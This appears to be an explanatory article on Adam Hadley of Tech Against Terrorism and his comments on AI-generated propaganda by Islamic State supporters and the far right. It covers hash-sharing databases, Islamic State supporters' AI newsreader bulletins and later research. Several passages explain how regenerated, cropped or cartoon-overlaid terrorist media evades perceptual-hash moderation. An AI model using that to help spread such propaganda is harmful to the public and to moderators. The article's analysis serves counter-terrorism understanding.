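# Adam Hadley's press comments on AI-generated propaganda by Islamic State and other extremists

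## Who Adam Hadley is and how terrorist material is removed from the internet

Adam Hadley is the founder and executive director of Tech Against Terrorism, a London organisation that looks for terrorist material online and alerts the companies whose services carry it. Since 2023, reporters have often asked him to comment on the use of generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video in response to instructions, by Islamic State, neo-Nazis and other extremists. He has discussed how much extremists actually do with these tools and whether platforms' existing methods of removing terrorist material are adequate.

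### From a study of Dabiq to Tech Against Terrorism

Hadley studied physics and Arabic and worked in start-ups and consultancies before moving into counter-terrorism, he told the Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, in a 2025 interview. While later taking a master's degree in Middle Eastern studies at King's College London, he began analysing *Dabiq*, the English-language magazine of Islamic State, the jihadist group that then held territory in Iraq and Syria. He used natural language processing, the analysis of text by computer, to study how jihadists quote scripture selectively and how they handle abrogation, the doctrine in Islamic law that one ruling can override another.

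An official working at the UN Security Council noticed the dissertation, and Hadley joined a small research project on terrorists' use of the internet, which the Swiss government funded. The UN's Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED) and ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation, ran the project and had launched it in Geneva in April 2016, according to UN CTED's *CTED in joint project on private sector engagement*. When Hadley presented its interim recommendations in January 2017, Digital Watch's *Report for violent extremism online* described him as a project researcher and associate at ICT4Peace. The name Tech Against Terrorism became public that March, when the partners opened the project's second phase at a conference in Brussels, according to UN CTED's *Launch of “Tech Against Terrorism*. The usual founding date of 2016 therefore fits the project better than the name. The group's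 newer slogan, Tech Against Terrorism's *Disrupting Terrorism since 2015*, is harder to reconcile with the UN's dates.

Newspapers often call the group "UN-backed", which is fair, though the link is looser than the phrase suggests. The Security Council recognised the initiative in resolution 2395 of December 2017 (wording reproduced in ICT4Peace, 2018), and CTED still supports it. But Hadley does not speak for the UN, and Tech Against Terrorism describes itself as strictly independent and funded equally by democratic governments and the technology industry.

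### The consultancy

The Online Harms Foundation, a company, runs Tech Against Terrorism. Its entry in the British company register, Companies House's *Company Overview for ONLINE HARMS FOUNDATION (11656320)*, lists two directors: Hadley and QuantSpark Limited, the data and AI consultancy that he founded in 2016 and still heads. In conference slides, Hadley (2019) had already named a "QuantSpark Foundation" as the body implementing Tech Against Terrorism.

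Tech Against Terrorism has a team of five to ten people, and Hadley told the Combating Terrorism Center that it would not have survived this long on government grants and technology company funding alone. QuantSpark's specialists also helped on terms he called "almost pro bono", and the work would not have been viable at commercial rates.

QuantSpark makes its money by persuading organisations to adopt AI. Its entry in a British government catalogue of suppliers, Digital Marketplace's *QUANTSPARK LIMITED*, advertises "Transformation through Analytics and AI". Its clients include government and private firms, according to RUSI's *Adam Hadley CBE*, a contributor's biography from a London defence institute. In the 2025 interview, Hadley argued that governments had fallen far behind in using AI and that many worries about privacy were overblown. He also predicted that within a couple of years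 a system of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, could probably do the work of 400 people. He may be right on every count, but he has a stake in how powerful people believe AI to be, because these arguments encourage organisations to hire consultancies like QuantSpark.

This interest affects some of his statements more than others. A warning that terrorists will soon gain a great deal from AI makes AI defences look more urgent, so it should be checked against actual cases. His judgement in the same interview that AI had so far brought no big shift in terrorists' behaviour goes against QuantSpark's interest, which makes it somewhat more credible. But that remark also partly served his own group, because he went on to say that the fuss about AI distracted from terrorist-run websites, which the group tracks.

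### Finding and reporting the material

The group's main tool is the Terrorist Content Analytics Platform (TCAP), which it launched in November 2020 with Canadian government support. TCAP is designed to address the way terrorist groups distribute their material. On what analysts call a beacon platform, often a messaging channel, they post links to copies on file-sharing services, text-sharing sites and their own websites. If one host deletes its copy, the others remain available.

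Tech Against Terrorism's *Terrorist Content Analytics Platform Transparency Report*, which covers the year to November 2022, describes the process. Analysts monitor the channels, and automated scrapers collect links from them. The analysts then check who made each item and discard anything they cannot attribute to a listed group. The list follows the terrorist designations of democratic states and bodies such as the UN and the EU. It covers Islamic State and its provinces, al-Qaeda and its affiliates, and a few far-right groups such as Atomwaffen Division, along with manifestos and livestreams by certain attackers.

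After that, the work is mostly automatic. The TCAP computes a code called a hash from the item and archives the item. If the host has registered for alerts, the TCAP emails it the link, the name of the terrorist group and a warning about any graphic content. The TCAP then keeps checking whether the link still works. The alert is only advice, so the host decides what to do.

That year the group's staff submitted 18,995 links, and the TCAP sent 10,174 alerts to 57 companies. About 82 per cent of the reported links were offline when the group compiled its figures, but only 47 per cent of those on archiving services were. Some links may have gone offline for other reasons, so the figure does not quite measure what the alerts achieved. The automatic checker also makes mistakes. Companies disputed its findings 36 times, a small number compared with the total alerts, and staff corrected 35 of those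 findings.

The material is fairly easy to find. In a later exercise, Tech Against Terrorism found 10,000 links in 30 days using keyword searches on publicly accessible platforms.

### Hashes

An alert deals with only one link, so platforms use hashes to stop the same file from reappearing elsewhere. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Platforms can use it to recognise the file without keeping a copy, and nobody can turn it back into the original file.

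The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), the industry body that runs the best-known shared database of such codes, describes two main types. A cryptographic hash identifies exact copies. Changing a single pixel or saving the file in another format produces a completely different code. A match is therefore very reliable, but the method is very easy to evade. A perceptual hash records roughly what a picture looks like, so similar pictures get similar codes, and the platform measures how far apart two codes are.

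Suppose a program reduces a propaganda poster to an eight-by-eight grid of light and dark squares and records the grid as a code of 64 bits (ones and zeros). The platform treats an upload as a match if its code differs from the poster's by 10 bits or fewer. If someone saved the poster again at lower quality and uploaded it, the code might differ by 4 bits, and the platform would catch the copy, whereas a cryptographic hash would miss it. If someone cropped the poster heavily and pasted a large cartoon across the middle, the code might differ by 20 bits, and the copy would get through.

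*Artificial Intelligence*, a policy brief from GIFCT and a German political foundation (Saltman and Gilmour, 2025), describes footage of the 2019 Christchurch mosque attacks in which someone had laid cartoon "minions" over the victims to escape detection.

### Sharing the codes

Hash-sharing extends the method from one company to many. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded GIFCT in 2017. Twitter, now called X, left in 2025. By November 2026, GIFCT had 44 member companies (GIFCT, 2026).

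GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) describes the procedure. One member finds a terrorist video on its service and computes a hash. If the video meets the database's criteria, the hash goes into the database with labels for the kind of content but no data about users. When somebody later uploads the video to a second member's service, that service computes a hash of the upload, finds the match and passes the upload to a human reviewer. The company then applies its own rules. Adding a hash to the database never deletes anything on another company's platform.

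The review step is needed because innocent images can match by chance, as the invented poster example can illustrate. Two random 64-bit codes differ in 32 places on average, and they come within 10 of each other about once in 100 million comparisons. But a platform compares each upload with a whole library. GIFCT's database held about 329,000 distinct images at the end of 2025. Against that many random codes, roughly one innocent upload in 300 would match something by chance. Real systems can use longer codes to reduce this rate, but a looser threshold still catches more innocent images along with more doctored copies.

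The database held about 408,000 distinct items, including videos and a couple of hundred texts, and about 2.4 million hashes. GIFCT members do not necessarily use the database. GIFCT named 23 companies and services that had connected or were connecting to it, and TikTok, which became a member in 2025, was not among them.

Tech Against Terrorism also offers its own *Hash List API*, which lets platforms download cryptographic and perceptual hashes in bulk. The group's archive of 53,990 files has yielded hashes for 213,512 pieces of content, while databases for child sexual abuse material often hold millions. Tech Against Terrorism attributes the difference partly to the decades of law and investment behind efforts against child abuse material, and partly to the nature of terrorist material. Terrorist groups publish irregularly, and whether an item breaks the rules often depends on context,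 since a clip from an execution video may be posted as propaganda, evidence or news.

Another limit of hash-sharing is that it can recognise only items somebody has already found, whatever the matching threshold. *Defining the Delta Between Hashed Terrorist Content and All Terrorist Content* (Raffish, 2021) addressed the gap between what the databases contain and what terrorists put online. Hadley's later warning that AI could defeat hash-sharing is based on the same gap.

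### Official and supporter media

Islamic State runs its official media outlets itself, as it ran *Dabiq*. Supporter media are made by sympathisers, who may not belong to any group or take direction from anyone, and who often reuse official footage, logos and speeches in their videos and posters. An official outlet's use of an AI tool therefore reflects a decision by the organisation, whereas a generated image posted by a supporter shows only that one person had access to an image generator.

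Writers do not always distinguish between the categories. Saltman and Gilmour reported that more refined AI images now appear across "official ISIS-affiliated publications", a phrase that could cover either category, and cited an article whose title refers to "Pro-IS" propaganda.

The distinction between official and supporter-made content also affects what Hadley's group, Tech Against Terrorism, can count. As of its report on 2022, its platform, the TCAP, had taken in only official content, because attribution to a designated group gives companies a firm legal reason to remove an item and protects other people's speech. The platform would have excluded a sympathiser's AI-made video even if thousands of people had watched it. Its figures from those years are therefore a poor guide to supporters' experiments with AI, though they may be a good guide to Islamic State's own output.

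### What a press comment can establish

Most of what the public hears from Hadley is a sentence or two in someone else's article. The reporter chose the question and the words to print, and usually left out the reasoning behind them. His own organisation also simplifies his remarks. Tech Against Terrorism's *In the News*, a page of press clippings, includes his remark that TikTok remained a target for extremists "despite proactive steps taken". The heading above it, "Large Platforms Remain A Target For Exploitation", leaves out the concession and generalises from TikTok to large platforms.

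It is just as easy to misattribute Tech Against Terrorism's statements to Hadley. The organisation's *Adam Hadley on UK plans to teach children to spot extremist content* includes press clippings that cite different speakers. In one, the organisation issues an "urgent alert" about riots in Britain. In another, Hadley himself says that X bore a moral responsibility for any violence resulting from extremist posts. A third, on Islamic State's reaction to Donald Trump's election victory, quotes Lucas Webber, an analyst at Tech Against Terrorism. The organisation also publishes assessments under its own name, and when it writes "we assess" about generative AI, the assessment is the organisation's. Hadley may well agree with it, but he is on record only where a reporter or host names him as the speaker.

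Longer interviews are better evidence of Hadley's views because they include his caveats. In his interview with the Combating Terrorism Center, he played down AI's effect so far and, moments later, called AI agents a big threat "down the line". A reporter who quoted only one of those remarks could have made him seem like a sceptic or an alarmist. Even in long interviews, spoken figures need care. Hadley said in the same interview that his group had reported "hundreds of thousands of pieces of content", but at the end of 2024 Tech Against Terrorism gave totals of just over 55,000 links identified and 34,000 alerts sent. He may have been counting files, since a single link can lead to a folder of them.

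## AI-generated images and the warning about hash-sharing, 2023 to 2024

In November 2023, Hadley warned that AI could undermine hash-sharing, the method platforms use to recognise terrorist material they have already found. The Jerusalem Post reported him as saying that if terrorists began manipulating images at scale with generative AI, this "could well destroy hash-sharing as a solution". He called it "a massive risk" and gave a rough timescale of "six months or so", but did not claim that anyone had done it yet.

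### Why a regenerated picture gets through

In the invented example from the previous section, the platform caught copies of a poster if their 64-bit codes differed from the original's by no more than 10 bits. Suppose a supporter gives that poster to an image generator and asks for the same scene with new lighting, another background and the fighters in different poses. The slogan and logo stay the same. The new picture's code differs from the original's by 28 bits, so the platform misses it, although anyone who knew the poster would recognise it.

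Loosening the threshold to 28 bits would not solve the problem, because unrelated codes differ by only 32 bits on average. If codes behaved like random numbers, a platform using that threshold would match a single holiday photograph to more than 60,000 of the 329,000 images in GIFCT's database. Longer codes would produce fewer false matches, but still too many. With 256-bit codes and the same proportion of bits changed, about one unrelated image in 40 would match.

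The platform could instead add the new picture's hash to the database, which works well as long as people keep reposting that picture. If supporters post one poster 1,000 times, an analyst who finds a single copy lets platforms catch the other 999. But if they post 1,000 generated versions once each, finding one doesn't help platforms catch the rest. Hadley's phrase "at scale" is therefore essential to the argument, because a few altered posters are only a nuisance, while thousands of one-off versions would remove the repetition that hash-sharing depends on.

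Saltman and Gilmour noted that GIFCT's members had encountered altered and synthetic material designed to bypass moderation before generative AI was in wide use. One event can account for a large part of the database. GIFCT counted 90,772 hashes labelled for the Christchurch attack and 119,764 for a 2022 killing in Udaipur, India, which the attackers had filmed. Those totals probably include clips, still frames and several types of hash for the same file, as well as edited copies. Companies could respond to hand-made edits by adding more hashes, but AI makes each new version much easier to produce and can change far more of the picture than a crop or a filter does.

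Hash-sharing never caught wholly new material. A picture that a neo-Nazi generates from a written description is in no database at first, and neither was a new drawing or photograph in 2015. Once somebody finds the picture, its hash works like any other. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British body that works against child sexual abuse material, already puts AI images on the same hash list as real ones if they are realistic enough to pass for photographs, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. A large number of new AI pictures would overwork analysts and leave more material undetected, but the hashes would still work.

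Accounts of the warning often treat altered copies of known content and entirely new content as the same problem. Tech Against Terrorism's *Early Terrorist Adoption of Generative AI*, a short summary of the group's research, warns that AI variations of "pre-existing and new content" could make hash tools obsolete. The Jerusalem Post went further and listed an Islamic State supporters' guide to using AI securely, some pro-al-Qaeda posters and a far-right guide to making memes as examples of content that had supposedly begun to evade existing defences. All three were new, so a hash database would have missed them on first appearance even if people had made them by hand.

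### The November 2023 briefing

Those examples came from *Early Terrorist Experimentation with Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a briefing that Tech Against Terrorism published the same month. It described a handful of cases, most of them media from supporters.

One far-right channel on a messaging app, with 360 messages, was devoted to racist, antisemitic and pro-Nazi images, which its users had allegedly made with a legitimate app from Google's Play Store. Far-right figures had also produced a "guide to memetic warfare" that explained how to make extremist memes with AI image tools.

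Among jihadists, a pro-al-Qaeda outlet had used images that analysts judged highly likely to be AI-generated in several posters. A pro-Islamic State technical support group had advised supporters on how to use ChatGPT safely. Another Islamic State supporter claimed to have put a message from the group's leaders through an open-source AI transcription tool. *The Next Paradigm-Shattering Threat?* (Wells, 2024), a study by a former head of research at the UN's counter-terrorism directorate, reports that the supporter turned the Arabic speech into Arabic, Indonesian and English text. This was probably the most useful application in the briefing, since translation had previously depended on a few skilled volunteers. But it posed no threat to image hashes, and it did not show that Islamic State itself had adopted AI, since the official outlets had only published the original speech.

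The briefing also covered the Israel-Hamas war, which had begun a month earlier. Some of this material was official, as Hamas's armed wing had shared several AI-generated or AI-enhanced posters on its own channels, but the analysts judged the number of AI images of the war to be negligible. That is hard to reconcile with The Jerusalem Post's report that Hadley had described a "sudden surge" in AI-generated content, particularly around the war, though the phrase is the newspaper's paraphrase. The number could have risen suddenly from almost nothing and still been negligible, but a reader of the article would have pictured much more AI-generated content than the analysts had found.

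Wells called the data set "fairly small" but said it illustrated the most obvious use of the technology, making propaganda. None of these cases involved running known propaganda through a generator to defeat a hash match, so Hadley's warning was a forecast based on what the tools could do.

Tech Against Terrorism also drew up six categories of possible misuse, which it repeated in its explainer *Terrorist Use of Generative AI*. The right-hand column below is an inference from how hashes work.

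| Category | What a terrorist could do | Bearing on hash-sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Media spawning | Turn one image or video into thousands of altered versions | Direct: the versions may not match the original |
| Variant recycling | Remake old propaganda as "new" releases | Direct, for the same reason |
| Subverting moderation | Design versions specifically to pass existing checks | Direct where those checks use hashes |
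| Fully synthetic propaganda | Generate speeches, images or interactive settings from nothing | None at first, as no earlier copy exists, but analysts have more to find |
| Automated multilingual translation | Publish a text in many languages | Slight: the strain falls on people checking text by hand |
| Personalised propaganda | Tailor messages to recruit particular groups | Slight, unless each recipient gets a different file |

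The group wrote "could" in every category, but some later accounts use stronger wording. ADF Magazine (2026), which US Africa Command publishes, repeated the list but wrote that terrorists "can generate thousands of malicious variants" from one image. This is a reasonable statement about the software, but a reader might easily think it means terrorists were doing this.

### Low risk or massive risk

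The briefing found a "low risk of widespread adoption". In the same month, Hadley, the director of the organisation that published it, spoke of a massive risk and the possible end of hash-sharing.

The two statements can both be true. An unlikely event can still do great damage, and "risk" in ordinary speech covers both likelihood and damage. The statements also concern different periods. The briefing described early experiments, which the group's summary called "tentative" but "likely to be indicative" of future exploitation. An attack on hashes would not need many people either, because one competent propagandist with a generator could produce thousands of versions of an official video, even if jihadists showed no general enthusiasm for AI.

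Hadley's "six months or so" is harder to reconcile with the briefing, because it puts the danger close to the period when his analysts saw little adoption. Strictly, he said only that the possibility would be worrying by then, not that hash-sharing would fail by May 2024. Six months was still a bold timeframe given the evidence, and newspaper readers got the date and the word "massive" without the low-risk finding.

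### Counting the archive

The number most often associated with the briefing is 5,000. Tech Against Terrorism reported that it had archived "over 5,000 pieces" of AI-generated content from terrorist and violent extremist spaces. The explainer gives 5,000 as the number of items in the group's first analysis. DailyAI's *New report reveals how generative AI is being harnessed by terrorists* (2023) correctly presented the figure as a total.

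Best of AI's *Here's How Violent Extremists Are Exploiting Generative AI Tools*, a machine-written news summary, turned the figure into a weekly rate, with the group finding about 5,000 examples "each week". The summary is a weak source, and the weekly figure may have come from the article it condensed. In any case, that rate fits badly with the group's own account, because the whole archive would have represented about a week's work and the group would have passed 150,000 items by the following June.

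In June 2024, Hadley reported that he and his colleagues had archived "tens of thousands" of AI-generated images by far-right extremists, according to Tech Against Terrorism's *Neo-Nazis and AI*. This suggests a substantial increase in seven months, though the two figures are not directly comparable because the earlier one included jihadist material. The images are probably outside the TCAP's verified archive, because that platform focuses on official content.

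Neither figure measures how common AI propaganda is. An archive grows faster when analysts check more posts, even if nothing changes online. If analysts check 10,000 extremist posts one month and find 500 AI images, then check 20,000 the next month and find 1,000, the archive's monthly intake doubles, but AI images still make up 5 per cent of the posts checked. Hadley made much the same point about terrorist content in general in Tech Against Terrorism's *Beyond 10,000 URLs*, arguing that the organisation could detect potentially hundreds of thousands of items a month if it scaled up its efforts. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* similarly cautions that its count of AI videos depends partly on where its analysts are looking.

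A count of images is also weak evidence of how many people were involved or how many saw the images, because one enthusiast can generate hundreds in an evening and nobody may look at them.

To measure prevalence, researchers need a denominator. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) cited an analysis with one, which found that AI-generated content featured in about 2 per cent of posts on X by a range of British far-right groups and personalities between January and May 2025. But 2 per cent of a busy network's posts can easily fill an archive with tens of thousands of images. Both figures could be accurate, but they would give very different impressions of how widely the far right had adopted AI.

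### The Microsoft pilot

When the warning was issued, Hadley also said Tech Against Terrorism would work with Microsoft to see whether the group's archive could help create "a sort of gen AI detection system", according to the group's *Here's How Violent Extremists Are Exploiting Generative AI tools*.

Tech Against Terrorism announced that it would give Microsoft access to the TCAP's verified terrorist material. The partners would use it to test and improve Azure AI Content Safety, a Microsoft service that flags harmful text, images and video. The service would pick out possible terrorist content, whether or not AI had made it, and pass it to a human reviewer.

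This approach could in principle deal with both halves of the problem. A classifier is a program trained to sort items by what they appear to contain, so it might recognise the regenerated poster from its logo, slogan and armed figures, and might also recognise a completely new one. However, its errors are more difficult to deal with, because a news report and a propaganda video can contain the same footage. The partners hoped that newer AI would be better than rule-based systems at separating content that promotes extremism from content that opposes it. They planned to measure how much the tool missed, how often it flagged innocent material and whether it was biased. If it worked, smaller platforms and non-profits would get access through the TCAP.

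In Axios' *New Zealand's Ardern drafts AI in the fight against extremist content* (2023), Jacinda Ardern, the former New Zealand prime minister who had helped found the Christchurch Call against online extremism, mentioned the project as a promising use of AI. The partners had a stake in the project, since Microsoft was a founding funder of Tech Against Terrorism and both Microsoft and Hadley's consultancy sell AI services.

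The partners aimed to brief the public on their initial findings within six months, by about May 2024. No such briefing appears to have followed, so the accuracy figures that would have shown whether classifiers can make up for weakened hashes remain unavailable. The pilot may have failed, or Microsoft may have absorbed the work into its product without an announcement. When interviewers asked Hadley about his group's tools in 2025, he described the TCAP and the use of language models to check whether platforms had removed material, but did not mention Microsoft. Tech Against Terrorism has since turned to testing how much help AI models give would-be attackers, using a benchmark listed in its *Dispatches*.

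### Has hash-sharing weakened?

Three years after the warning, there is no public measurement showing that AI has weakened hash-sharing, though there are reports that extremists are trying to avoid detection. Blasiak (2025), in *Malicious Use of AI and the Race to Respond*, listed masking terrorist content among the uses for which evidence was growing, but added that most extremist uses of AI remained exploratory. Saltman and Gilmour said without qualification that people were using generative AI to alter material and evade moderation. Their example was the doctored Christchurch footage, which an ordinary video editor could produce. They also called for research comparing extremists' use of AI with similar activity using other tools. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the evasion is due to AI.

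*Generation ‘Slop Jihad’* (2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that tracks extremism, documents the closest match to Hadley's scenario. Its researchers found 150 low-quality AI videos on TikTok that glorified jihadist violence. The videos came from 71 accounts and had more than 5.4 million views in total. Much of the material the researchers reviewed reworked official propaganda, almost exactly as Tech Against Terrorism had described variant recycling in 2023. Supporters had turned Islamic State news bulletins into anime, and one user had remade a video of the group drowning caged prisoners with SpongeBob characters and pigs in orange jumpsuits.

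The researchers wrote that such cartoons "could evade moderation systems", but they were studying communities and did not test hashes. The SpongeBob video shares a plot with the original but hardly any pixels, so any comparison would surely fail to match them. Hash-sharing may never have had a chance to catch the TikTok videos, because GIFCT did not name TikTok among the companies connected to its database at the end of 2025. On 2 September 2026, 42 of the accounts were still active, and six days later all of them had gone.

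GIFCT's figures cannot settle the question. GIFCT's *Annual and Transparency Report 2024* (2025) put the database at 408,000 distinct items. A year later the total was about the same, although the number of hashes had risen by roughly 123,500. One would expect this if members were adding new versions of known material, but it could equally come from companies deleting old items while adding others, or from rounding. The share of terrorist uploads that match the database each year would be more useful, but GIFCT does not give it in the 2025 report. A laboratory could also run known propaganda through current image generators and count how many of the results still match, which would at least show how vulnerable the hashes are.

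One plausible reason for the lack of evidence is that terrorists have had little need to defeat hashes. In *A View from the CT Foxhole*, his 2025 interview with the Combating Terrorism Center, Hadley complained about "the sharing of obvious content on major social media platforms" and described terrorists as following the path of least resistance. The 10,000 links his group collected in 30 days also suggest this. A supporter who can post an official video unaltered and expect it to stay up for a while gains little by regenerating it, and may lose the authenticity that made it worth sharing. Supporters would have more reason to regenerate videos if platforms became much better at removing exact copies.

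## Islamic State's AI news presenters and how much AI has changed, 2024 to 2026

On 22 March 2024, Islamic State gunmen killed more than 140 people at Crocus City Hall, a concert venue near Moscow. Four days later, a 92-second video about the attack appeared on a server used by the group's supporters. In it, an AI-generated presenter in a helmet and fatigues read the news in Arabic while footage played beside him.

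On 15 March, shortly before the attack, a user called "Al Kurdi 500" urged fellow supporters to make daily news videos in the style of Al Jazeera and pointed out that AI would make this easier, according to The Washington Post's *These ISIS news anchors are AI fakes. Their propaganda is real* (2024). After the attack, another supporter, known as Hisad, made one and posted it on a server running Rocket.Chat, messaging software that groups can host on their own machines. He went on to make a series called News Harvest. It had six bulletins by 17 May, according to SITE Intelligence Group's *Extremist Movements are Thriving as AI Tech Proliferates* (2024), a report by Rita Katz, the monitoring company's co-founder.

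### From a written claim to a broadcast

Katz found that the presenter in the first bulletin recited, word for word, a report that Islamic State's news agency, Amaq, had published on 23 March, so AI did not write that script. Later bulletins drew on Amaq and on *al-Naba*, the group's weekly newspaper.

In *AI-Powered Jihadist News Broadcasts*, Federico Borgonovo (2024) identified three uses of AI in the videos. One tool generated the presenter, another turned text into Arabic speech, and a third moved the presenter's lips to match the speech. Hisad added official statements, pictures and the Islamic State logo, in a layout that imitated the big television networks.

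He still had to find the pictures himself, and he did it badly. Some bulletins about recent operations used images from 2017, 2022 or 2023, and a picture from Mozambique followed an item about Nigeria. Hisad had cropped some images to remove captions giving the place and date, so he seems to have known they did not match.

A second series began after gunmen killed four people, three of them Spanish tourists, in the Afghan province of Bamiyan on 17 May 2024. Within three days, supporters were sharing a 52-second bulletin in Pashto under the name "Khurasan TV". Another, about a car bombing in Kandahar, soon followed. In *ISKP*, Afghan Witness, a project that investigates events in Afghanistan from public sources, counted at least eight of these videos, the last from 6 June. In *Caliphate AI*, Mona Thakkar and Speckhard counted more than nine.

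Afghan Witness researchers matched several of the presenters to stock characters in a commercial video app. The user picks a character and types a script, and the app produces the voice and movement, so making Khurasan TV required little technical skill.

### Who made the bulletins

Several accounts attribute the Afghan bulletins to Islamic State Khorasan Province (ISKP), the group's affiliate in Afghanistan and Pakistan. VOA's *IS turns to artificial intelligence for advanced propaganda amid territorial defeats* reported that ISKP had produced the Bamiyan video. *ISKP begins broadcasting news in Pashto using AI* (2024), a notice from the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's anti-terrorism body (SCO RATS), said the same, based on a report by the website The Khorasan Diary. *Technology Evolves the Tactics*, an article from the British security research centre CREST, describes News Harvest as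 "ISIS' media division".

The evidence suggests that Islamic State supporters made both series. Steven Stalinsky, who directs the Middle East Media Research Institute, told The Washington Post that Islamic State's official arm had not made News Harvest. Afghan Witness found that Khurasan TV appeared to be acting independently and had not publicly worked with ISKP's established outlets, such as the Al Azaim Media Foundation. Thakkar and Speckhard also traced both series to supporters.

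The wording of the Bamiyan bulletin supports this view, because an official outlet is unlikely to have dropped the group's own vocabulary in a claim of responsibility. The presenter used "Daesh", the common Arabic acronym for Islamic State, instead of the official "soldiers of the Caliphate", and avoided the group's usual insults for Shia Muslims.

The Afghan Witness researchers could not get into Khurasan TV's invitation-only channel, so they could not rule out private contact with ISKP. But no published evidence shows such contact, and the official text and logos could easily have misled people who saw only the finished videos. Neither series is good evidence that Islamic State or ISKP had decided to use AI presenters.

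### Quality and reception

In August 2024, Borgonovo told the news site Context that the Moscow video was "quite good for an AI product" but average as propaganda. He considered its production quality exceptional for AI material from Islamic State's supporters, though it was less violent than much of what they posted. In his own article, he reported that users on the server responded favourably, offering advice, and that one asked for an English version.

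Thakkar also told VOA that the bulletins had received positive responses, and she expected supporters to work together on longer videos with better graphics. But her study with Speckhard describes complaints from supporters that the speech of Khurasan TV's presenters did not match their gestures. The maker replied that these were "trial versions". On TikTok, one clip drew more than 150 likes and comments, mostly hostile reactions from Taliban sympathisers, one of whom pointed out that the newsreader had no teeth.

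A user told Hisad that Islamic law forbade showing the faces of drawn or animated figures. Hisad consulted a sheikh, who told him to blur the AI presenter's face, and he did. According to Afghan Witness, some users still objected to any animated human figure, and others to the synthetic voice, because its makers would have trained it on recordings of "disbelievers". They suggested that he read the news himself over an animated Islamic State flag, but he kept using the presenter.

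Thakkar and Speckhard found no such objections to Khurasan TV, whose presenters wore Western suits and had unblurred faces. The religious objection was therefore real, but not all audiences raised it.

The researchers disagree about how far the Afghan bulletins spread. Thakkar and Speckhard called distribution "increasingly pervasive" and noted that an X account with over 18,000 followers, which impersonated the Taliban's foreign minister, had circulated the bulletins. Afghan Witness found that propaganda channels had not shared the videos extensively. Afghan Witness's finding fits the published figures better, since a follower count doesn't measure how many people watched and 150 likes and comments is a small response on TikTok.

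### Hadley's assessment in July 2025

Hadley does not appear to have commented publicly on either series. The Washington Post, VOA and Context quoted other specialists, and he did not mention AI presenters in his 2025 interview with the Combating Terrorism Center. An ADF Magazine article quotes him shortly after describing News Harvest, but his remark was about terrorists' use of AI in general.

In that July 2025 remark, he described terrorists as using AI "to accelerate existing activities rather than revolutionise their operational capabilities". He added that his organisation's research had "predicted exactly" this. The record only partly supports that claim. Tech Against Terrorism did expect limited adoption in its 2023 briefing, but Hadley warned at the time that AI might destroy hash-sharing, which would have been much more than an acceleration of existing activities.

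Hadley explained his reasoning more fully to the Combating Terrorism Center. He distinguished what terrorists could do with technology from what they actually do, and asked what explains the gap. He said they mostly use it to share content, talk to each other, look for bomb-making materials and carry out basic reconnaissance. He granted that technology had brought "some qualitative improvements" to their content. He was most worried about material personalised to radicalise a particular individual, but he put this at "0.01 percent of activity".

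Hadley gave no method for that figure, and Tech Against Terrorism does not seem to have published one. He did not specify whether "activity" meant posts, conversations or accounts. One item in 10,000 is also very hard to measure, since it would amount to five or six of the roughly 55,000 links his group had identified by the end of 2024. Much personalised persuasion would take place in private chats, where outsiders cannot count it. The figure is best understood as meaning "very rare". It also covers only personalised material, so it is not an estimate of how much terrorist propaganda involves AI.

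### How well the assessment fits the evidence

The bulletins mostly support Hadley. Islamic State had been publishing claims of responsibility for years, and the presenters read out more of them. Using AI was faster than filming a human newsreader but slower than publishing text, since the first video appeared three days after Amaq's text about Moscow.

The format did not catch on either. In September 2025, Wells wrote that AI news anchors "have not become established methodologies" and that extremists still relied mainly on conventional audio, video and images. He found little evidence that terrorist material had surged or that AI-made propaganda resonated more with its audience. He contrasted this with organised crime, where AI had already made several kinds of fraud much easier. Many of the tools are cheap and simple enough for either group to use, so a lack of access cannot easily explain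 terrorists' slower adoption.

Research from 2026 largely agrees. For *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, a study for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Clara Broekaert and Clarke searched the open channels of Islamic State's main Rocket.Chat server in five languages. They concluded that AI had so far extended earlier practices, and found little evidence that AI-assisted propaganda and translation had enlarged the group's audience or brought in more recruits. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, by Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, likewise found gains in efficiency but limited evidence of greater capability. At the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, Daniel Byman and V.S. Subrahmanian expected AI to lower barriers to propaganda, recruitment and planning without transforming terrorism overnight, in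 *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*.

These judgements are not fully independent of Hadley's, because Glazzard and his co-authors cite Tech Against Terrorism's 2023 research, and Broekaert and Clarke quote Hadley's warning about AI agents. But Broekaert and Clarke also collected their own evidence from the server, so their agreement with him is more valuable.

Two developments fit his assessment less well. The first is official encouragement to use AI. In June 2025, a month before his remarks, ISKP's magazine *Voice of Khorasan* called the use of AI *fard al-'ayn*, a religious duty for every individual Muslim. Al Azaim, its publisher, soon withdrew that ruling as a mistake but left the rest of the article in place, and the next issue again gave advice on AI. Broekaert and Clarke found the advice shallow. It included using AI to come up with ideas for a modest-fashion business.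 They also argue that Islamic State's innovations often begin with supporters and win official approval later, a pattern the magazine fits. Official outlets also appear to have used AI for images and translation, though Broekaert and Clarke relied partly on software that detects AI-written text and could not confirm it.

The second development is the spread of AI videos among young supporters. The Afghan Witness researchers predicted in 2024 that AI newscasts would probably be a passing trend, popular with younger supporters. They were right about the newscasts, but younger supporters went on to other kinds of AI video. By September 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) was describing "Slop Jihad" as reshaping jihadists' online communities and visual style. The TikTok videos in its study averaged about 36,000 views each. Nothing published about the news presenters suggests an audience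 that large.

Hadley's phrase "no big shift" was reasonable in July 2025 but would be harder to defend as a description of supporters' media in late 2026. The cartoons on TikTok do not contradict his narrower claim that AI had not revolutionised terrorists' operational capabilities. Their view counts do not show that anyone joined Islamic State or planned an attack, and some people presumably watched because the videos were absurd.

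### How cheaper propaganda could change the threat

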